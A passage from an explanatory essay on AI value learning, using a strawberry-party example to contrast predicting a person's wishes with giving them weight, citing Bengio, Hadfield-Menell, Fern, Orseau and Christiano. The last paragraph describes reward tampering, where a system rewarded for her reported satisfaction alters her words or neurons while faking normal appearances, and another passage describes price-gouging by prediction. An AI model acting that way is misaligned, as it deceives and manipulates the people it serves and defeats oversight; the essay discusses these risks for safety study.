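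The calculation for the party assumes that we know how often the woman accepts strawberries she doesn't want. Nobody observes that directly, so the predictor has to infer it from her other words and actions, which leave the same ambiguity between a person's reward and planner. Bengio and colleagues say that a hypothesis has to get its meaning from the broader pattern of evidence, because its wording alone isn't enough. They set requirements for this contextualisation but don't provide an algorithm. The evidence might favour "she wants a strawberry" over "she would say so in private", or it might fit both equally well.

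Under the assumptions of their safety theorem, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through many coordinated errors. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the predictor to help the woman.

### Predicting people and caring about them

All these proposals have to get information about the woman's wishes to the part of the AI that chooses actions. Having that information doesn't determine whether that part gives her wishes any weight. A con man may understand exactly what his victim hopes for and use that knowledge to rob her, while an anaesthetist predicts a patient's response to a drug from body weight and chemistry, and does so for the patient's sake.

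The same is true of machines. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their game with earlier work by Fern and colleagues, who modelled the human as part of the robot's environment, with a hidden goal. That robot could not represent the human's incentive to teach it, but it was still designed to help her achieve her goal. We could go further and leave goals out of the robot's predictions altogether. It could forecast the woman's behaviour from her neurons, while a separate decoder, which people had checked, gave its planner her goal. The robot would then be treating her as a device by Orseau and colleagues' definition, but she would still get the strawberry she wanted.

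A system could also classify her as an agent and ignore her wishes. A program that sells strawberries might predict perfectly when she will crave one and raise the price each time. Bengio and colleagues' predictor is meant to forecast people's plans and deceptions without adopting any of their goals. It therefore won't adopt her goal of getting a strawberry, so the designers of the surrounding software have to make that software take her goal into account.

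The goal designers give a system can matter more than how it predicts a person. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the person's reward function stays fixed, so the robot gains nothing by changing her tastes to match the food available. But if designers reward a system whenever she says she got what she wanted, it could score just as well by changing what she says. Christiano and colleagues worry about a case like this, in which tiny computers control some of a person's neurons and make everything look normal on camera. She would then thank the robot for a strawberry even if it hadn't brought one.
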